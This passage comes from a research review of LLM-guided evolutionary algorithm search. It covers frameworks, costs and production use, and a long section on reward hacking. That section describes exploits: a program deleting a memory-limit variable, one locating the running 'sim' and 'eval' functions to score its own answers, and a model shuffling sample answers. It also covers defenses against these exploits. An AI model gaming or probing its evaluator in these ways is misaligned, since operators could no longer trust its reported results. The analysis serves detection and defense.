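The researchers compared SimpleEvol with FunSearch and two more elaborate frameworks, EoH and ReEvo, using ten models from 2024 and 2025, the strongest of which was GPT-5 mini. Each framework could write 820 programs per run. The tasks included planning a salesman's tour of many cities and routing delivery vehicles. The team wanted to know how much each framework gains from a better model, and its measure, intelligence conversion efficiency (ICE), works like this:

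1. Rate each model on four standard benchmarks relative to the weakest model, and take the geometric mean. A model with twice the weakest model's score on two benchmarks and the same score on the other two gets (2 × 2 × 1 × 1)^(1/4), or 1.41.
2. Turn each framework's result into a performance score of 1 ÷ gap, where the gap is how much worse its solutions are than a near-optimal reference. A gap of 5 percent gives 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20.
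3. Fit a straight line to performance against model rating. The slope is the framework's ICE.

A separate index of how handcrafted a framework is adds the number of parts that steer the search, the number of different kinds of model call, and the logarithm of the total calls. The results were:

| Framework | Handcraftedness | ICE, salesman's tour | ICE, delivery routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
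| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

The pattern is consistent, but ICE partly measures how good a framework is to begin with. Suppose framework A has gaps of 20 percent with a weak model and 10 percent with a strong one, while B has gaps of 10 and 5 percent. The strong model halves the gap in both cases, but A's performance rises from 5 to 10 and B's from 10 to 20, so B's ICE is twice as high.

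LEVI would probably count as more handcrafted than ReEvo, because it makes at least four kinds of model call after the seed phase and has a separate schedule for paradigm shifts. Zhu and colleagues and Tanveer could still both be right, because SimpleEvol's lead was clearest with the better models, while LEVI's structure is meant to help weak ones. SimpleEvol also needed some structure with GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. Without the summaries, its gap on tours of 50 cities grew from 10.0 to 13.2 percent.

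### A search for quantum codes

In a project at IBM Research, much of the work took place outside the search loop. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to look for quantum error-correcting codes, which protect information by spreading it over many qubits. The language model wrote programs that generate whole families of codes, so one good program could produce codes of many sizes.

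The researchers designed the archive around the problem, sorting programs by how many sizes they worked for and how many useful codes they produced. A two-second test rejected about 30 percent of the programs before the slower checks. These checks mattered because the search at first settled on codes that stored a lot of information but gave almost no protection against errors, and a standard estimation method did not detect this weakness.

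Five rounds of search, about 1,650 iterations in all, found 465 distinct codes. The usual figure of merit is the number of protected qubits times the square of the code's distance (its resistance to errors), divided by the total number of qubits. A well-known code with 144 qubits scores 12. One new code from the search matches that score, and another, with 288 qubits, scores 8 (16 × 12² ÷ 288).

The models cost about $400, or 24 cents per iteration, over 100 times the estimated average cost of a LEVI call. A cheaper model could have saved most of that. But the project also took about 140 hours of computing, or five minutes per iteration. If a small model had needed ten times as many candidates, and each had taken as long to check, the project would have taken about 1,400 hours of computing.

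### Whether newer models change the trade-off

The published scores that LEVI beat came from runs with GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have overtaken. Claude Opus 4.6 is the only later frontier model in these comparisons, and its results are mixed. With Opus 4.6, OpenEvolve's fees on Cloudcast fell from 707.8 in Tanveer's table to 627.2 and ShinkaEvolve's from 812.7 to 627.8, while EvoX's hardly changed. All three scored lower on transactions with Opus 4.6 than in their published runs, and about the same on EPLB and LLM-SQL.

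On the five shared problems, LEVI's published scores beat or tied those of all three fixed frameworks, even when they ran a stronger model, Opus 4.6. This is some of the best support for Tanveer's argument that the harness matters. A better model did help when Qu and colleagues also changed the harness to suit it, but CORAL still beat LEVI on only one problem.

Cheap models have improved too. At OpenRouter's prices, a call that sends 5,000 tokens and receives 2,000 costs about 0.085 cents with Qwen-3.5-Flash and 0.105 cents with the Qwen model in LEVI. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, Qwen-3.5-Flash alone had higher average scores than the stronger Qwen-3.5-Plus on transactions and Prism, at less than half the cost. Qwen-3.5-Plus did better on both circle-packing problems.

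Nobody has yet tested LEVI against an agent that uses one of the strongest models of late 2026. Such an agent might find better algorithms than LEVI on more problems, as CORAL did on transactions. LEVI would probably keep its price advantage on problems that reward many small improvements and can be scored quickly. But as models improve, cheap ones may become good enough to run the search themselves, which would remove much of the need for LEVI's fixed rules.

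### Where the results conflict

Many of the apparent disagreements come from differences in models, budgets and tasks:

| Test | Tasks | Models | Limit per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanveer, same-model test | 2 systems | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 750 working programs | LEVI beat the other frameworks |
| Gideoni and colleagues | 9 mathematical | Gemini 2.5 | $20 | Sampling roughly equaled ShinkaEvolve |
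| Gupta and colleagues | 3 mathematical | Four open models, 3 to 120 billion parameters | 160 to 1,600 calls | No harness reliably beat a simple baseline |
| Qu and colleagues | 6 mathematical, 5 systems | Claude Opus 4.6 | Three hours or 100 iterations | An agent beat or tied fixed frameworks |
| Zhu and colleagues | 3 routing and scheduling | Ten models up to GPT-5 mini | 820 programs | Simpler frameworks gained more from better models |
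| Luo and colleagues | 2 mathematical, 2 systems | Qwen-3.5-Flash and Plus | Cost of 100 strong-model generations | LEVI's routing rule did worse than random choice |
| Hieu and colleagues | 7 mathematical, 4 systems | Qwen3-30B-A3B with GPT-5 or Kimi | Three hours | LEVI was cheaper, with similar scores |

Results conflict most on transaction scheduling. Tanveer reports that LEVI beat every rival on this problem, but Hieu and colleagues found that it came last with GPT-5 and first with Kimi. The low score with GPT-5 could be due to chance, since LEVI's three runs varied widely. The low score also fits Tanveer's finding that calls to a larger model help little on this problem. Repeating the test with Tanveer's settings and the full $12.50 would show whether the published score is typical.

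Teams also disagree about whether varied archives help. Gupta and colleagues found no reliable benefit from adding MAP-Elites and islands. Hieu and colleagues report that SpecEvo's score on placing points in a triangle fell by 6 to 8 percent when they removed either half of its descriptor. But these drops could be chance, because the team averaged only three runs and the complete version's scores had a standard deviation of about 6 percent. On packing circles in a rectangle, the same changes lowered the score by less than half a percent.

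This question takes little compute to investigate because Gupta and colleagues released their run records. These include the baseline runs with Qwen3-4B on the triangle problem, each with 1,600 model calls. Anyone could run LEVI five times with the same model and number of calls, then check whether its best score is higher than five baseline runs would normally produce.

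## Cheap search in working systems, and flawed scoring functions

The experiments so far used fixed benchmarks, but Tanveer wants search to be cheap enough for operators to re-optimize their own working systems, perhaps every night.

### The cost of a nightly search

The yearly costs given earlier for a nightly search cover only the calls to language models. The operator also needs machines to evaluate candidates and engineers to review and test the winner. Suppose evaluation takes five hours a night on a machine that costs $1 an hour, and an engineer who costs $100 an hour spends half an hour on each new program:

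| Yearly cost | $4.50 a run | $15 a run | $30 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $1,643 | $5,475 | $10,950 |
| Evaluation machine | $1,825 | $1,825 | $1,825 |
| Review and testing | $18,250 | $18,250 | $18,250 |
| **Total** | **$21,718** | **$25,550** | **$31,025** |

With these assumptions, a search that costs 3.3 to 6.7 times as much in model calls costs only 1.2 to 1.4 times as much overall. Writing the scoring function adds a one-time cost to every column.

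An operator could save far more by searching less often. A monthly LEVI run would cost about $710 a year, including the review. Nobody seems to have tested whether nightly searches work better than monthly ones, or whether a program tuned to one day's traffic beats a general program the next day. The spot-scheduling experiments give some reason for doubt, since a policy evolved on one pattern of availability performed badly on others.

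The other way to save money is to drop the nightly review. Without it, the price of model calls matters much more, but the operator depends almost entirely on the scoring function.

### Search in production

The best-documented production use is at Google. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found had already run for over a year in Borg, which assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. The rule recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also sped up one of Gemini's calculations by 23 percent, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

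By May 2026, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips, known as TPUs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a job that had taken people months. AlphaEvolve also reduced the data that Spanner, a Google database, writes to storage for each request by 20 percent.

Google opened AlphaEvolve to general customers in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). Among the early users, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. The logistics company FM Logistic made its routes 10.4 percent more efficient, and Google Cloud reports that the pilot in Poland now runs in production.

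These figures come from the company that sells AlphaEvolve, and the two Google DeepMind announcements omit the cost of the searches and the number that failed. The Borg rule also fits the older approach, in which a company searches once and keeps using the result. The rule is good evidence that search can improve working systems, but not that operators should repeat the search every night.

The amount saved also depends on the size of the operator. For a company that spends $1 million a year on computing, a 0.7 percent saving is $7,000, which would pay for monthly LEVI runs with a review but not for the nightly runs in the table.

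The closest example to Tanveer's plan comes from Datadog, a company that makes software for monitoring computer systems. Menon, Kulkarni and Nalla (2025) described its search framework, BitsEvolve, on the ADRS blog. At first, people had to choose the code to optimize, run the benchmarks and deploy the results. Datadog later automated all of this for Unicron, its service for combining measurements over time. The automated system works in four steps:

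1. A language model proposes faster code.
2. The system formally verifies certain safety properties, which means proving them mathematically.
3. It runs the new code on real production traffic alongside the old code, a method called shadow testing.
4. It swaps the better code into the running service.

Shadow testing suits a service like Unicron because the old and new code should give the same answers. It is harder to use for a scheduler, whose decisions change what happens next. If the new scheduler would have put a job on a different machine, the recorded traffic can't fully show how the job would have run there.

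There appears to be no public account of a company using LEVI in production, or of any of its published programs entering service.

### How a search exploits a flawed scoring function

In reward hacking, a search raises a program's score by exploiting a mistake in the scoring function instead of solving the problem. In LEVI's toy bin-packing example, an illegal packing scores 110 and a perfect one scores 100. Limiting how full a bin can be doesn't completely fix this, because a program that returns no bins wastes no space, so it scores 100 too. The scoring function also has to check that every item appears exactly once.

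A single exploit can dominate a run. Unless LEVI rescales the scores, its selection rule at a temperature of 1.2 would choose the program with 110 points about 4,000 times as often as one with 100. Programs without the exploit would remain in other cells of the archive, but the search would hardly ever use them as parents.

Cheng and colleagues found exploits on three of the problems in LEVI's main comparison. On EPLB, a program balanced the load well by giving zero weight to 97 percent of the experts. In a model with 64 experts, that would leave about two with any weight. The researchers then changed the scoring function to require at least one copy of every expert.

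On Prism, a language model deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. The program caught the resulting runtime error and continued without a limit. On Cloudcast, a program cut costs by 90 percent by failing to send some of the data.

The last two exploits were possible because the model could rewrite the whole file. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits to a marked section of code and keeping fixed rules, such as the memory limit, outside it. They allow full rewrites only when the search needs more variety. They also recommend scoring several qualities at once and adding tests to catch cheating.

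By default, LEVI lets the model rewrite the whole program, which does not include the scoring function. The Prism program in Tanveer's appendix has a line that sets each GPU's memory to 80 gigabytes. A later mutation could raise that number, so the scoring function needs its own copy of the limit.

Keeping the scoring function outside the program doesn't fully protect it either. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes a Cloudcast program, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, that searched the currently running functions for names such as "sim" and "eval". It then tried to use them to score several answers and return the best one. Such a program would be useless in a real network, which has no scoring function.

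The researchers found this exploit by reading the programs. Genuine programs reached a score of about 0.01, while exploits typically exceeded 0.015, so the researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015. This fix is crude because it would also discard a real breakthrough that scored above the cutoff and would miss any exploit that scored below it.

LEVI's scoring function calls the candidate directly, so a candidate could look for it in the same way. A safer design would run the candidate in a separate process that receives only the input and returns only the answer.

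### Whether smaller models do this more often

Tanveer writes in the March post that smaller models are more likely to exploit a scoring function, but gives no data. The research paper doesn't measure this either, and evidence from related settings is mixed.

The best support comes from *SpecBench* (2026), which tested coding agents on long programming tasks. Weak and strong models both did well on the tests they could see. Even the strongest models scored lower on hidden tests, but the drop tended to be smaller for stronger models. However, such a drop can also come from code that simply handles new cases badly.

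*Frontis-MA1* (2026), a report on training models to do machine-learning engineering, also describes reward hacking, particularly in smaller models. One model shuffled the sample answers and submitted them as its solution. These are observations from training, not a measured comparison.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), by contrast, a model with 1.5 billion parameters had a hacking rate of only 8 percent, and hacking became substantial only above a certain model size. A very small model may not be capable enough to find flaws in the scoring function.

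Training also affects how often models use exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9 percent of runs with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, compared with 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3. The two models are the same size, but R1-Zero was trained further with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of this research, draws no general conclusion about the effect of size.

None of these studies compared small and large models in an evolutionary search. Cheng and colleagues found their exploits in searches that used some of the strongest models of 2025, so using a frontier model doesn't remove the risk. A direct test would be to run LEVI with a scoring function that has a known flaw and count the exploits from Qwen and Gemini separately.

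The number of candidates may affect the risk of an exploit more than the size of the model does. If one candidate in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring function, a run with 100 candidates has about a 10 percent chance of producing an exploit, and a LEVI run with 2,500 candidates has about a 92 percent chance. A single exploit may be enough to ruin the run, because the search returns the program with the highest score.

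### Checking the results of unattended runs

A large search can also give misleading results when no program cheats. Suppose all candidates are equally good, but each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The top scorer among 100 candidates would score about 2.5 points too high, and the top scorer among 2,500 about 3.5 points too high. The operator therefore needs to test the winner on traffic that wasn't used in the search.

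Even a held-out test will produce errors if an operator runs it every night. If no new program is ever better than the current one, a test with a 5 percent false-positive rate would approve about 18 replacements a year. Requiring a minimum improvement and testing on fresh traffic each time would reduce this number. Keeping the old program ready to restore would limit the damage from any mistaken replacements that remain.

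The test data also has to resemble real use. In *Why AI code optimization needs production-grounded benchmarks*, Ahmed and Bejda warn that an agent with the wrong benchmark finds real speedups for the wrong target. Their tool at Datadog builds its benchmarks from samples of real calls and measurements of which code uses the most processor time.

Giving the language model more detail about its results can make overfitting worse. On the spot problem, Cheng and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback:

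| Feedback to the model | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Total cost only | 7.7% |
| The five worst cases | 13.0% |
| A detailed breakdown of every case | 10.2% |

They also suggest penalizing long programs, to discourage solutions with stored answers for particular tests.

Another language model can do some of the reviewing. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, a framework in which a separate agent reads every candidate that passes evaluation. If the agent suspects an exploit, Vesper doesn't let that candidate become a parent.

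Reviewing every candidate this way would be expensive for LEVI. If Gemini 3 Flash reads 5,000 tokens and writes 200 for each review, checking 2,500 candidates costs about $7.75, more than the usual search. Checking only the programs that set a new best score would cost a few cents and catch the most harmful exploits.

Such reviewers can be accurate on simple tasks. In *EvilGenie* (2025), GPT-5 reviewed solutions to programming-contest problems with clear rules. It wrongly flagged one solution and, as far as the researchers knew, missed no exploits. The researchers expect exploits to be harder to detect in larger programs with more complex goals.

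Human review is still important because automatic tests mostly catch problems someone has anticipated. Cheng and colleagues added the rule about experts only after seeing the exploit. Reading LEVI's published programs also reveals possible failures that their scores don't reflect, such as a missed deadline and a crash with 31 GPUs.

At the rates in the cost table, half an hour of review costs $50, or 11 times as much as the search. An operator could limit this expense by reviewing only programs that pass the held-out test and save enough to be worth deploying.

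### Slow evaluations and AI research

Tanveer concedes that LEVI's price advantage shrinks when evaluation is slow or expensive. Cheng and colleagues say that each test may take hours of GPU time for weight compression (shrinking a trained model) and large-scale training.

By the earlier estimates, model calls cost 0.18 cents per LEVI candidate, 0.85 cents per candidate from Gemini 3 Flash alone, and 24 cents per iteration of IBM's search for quantum codes. The table below adds the cost of evaluation.

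| Cost of one evaluation | LEVI candidates for the price of one from Gemini alone | LEVI candidates for the price of one at 24 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.7 | 133 |
| 1 cent | 1.6 | 21 |
| 10 cents | 1.07 | 3.3 |
| $2 | 1.003 | 1.12 |

The bottom row roughly describes a search in which each candidate needs an hour on a GPU that rents for $2 an hour. If LEVI needed even 1 percent more candidates than a search with Gemini alone, it would cost more. Compared with a search using a model that costs 24 cents a call, LEVI would lose its cost advantage if it needed 12 percent more candidates.

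In AI research, LEVI is therefore best suited to work that can be tested quickly, such as balancing experts across GPUs, speeding up a calculation or managing a cache. Researchers can measure a change in training speed within minutes, but finding out whether a new training method produces a better model can take days. Improvements to the parts that are quick to test can still speed up AI development, as the 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time shows.

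Cascading evaluators, as Cheng and colleagues call them, are a partial solution. They run a quick, rough test first and use the slow one only on the best candidates. Suppose a full training test takes ten hours on a $2-an-hour GPU. Testing 2,500 candidates would cost $50,000. Training a small version of each for five minutes would cost about $420, and giving the best 25 the full test would add $500. By comparison, using LEVI's mix of models instead of Gemini alone would save only about $17.

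The quick test therefore affects the budget far more than the choice between these models does. But it only helps if it ranks candidates in roughly the same order as the full test would. A training method that learns quickly for five minutes and then stops improving would score well on the quick test, and a search could fill its archive with such methods.
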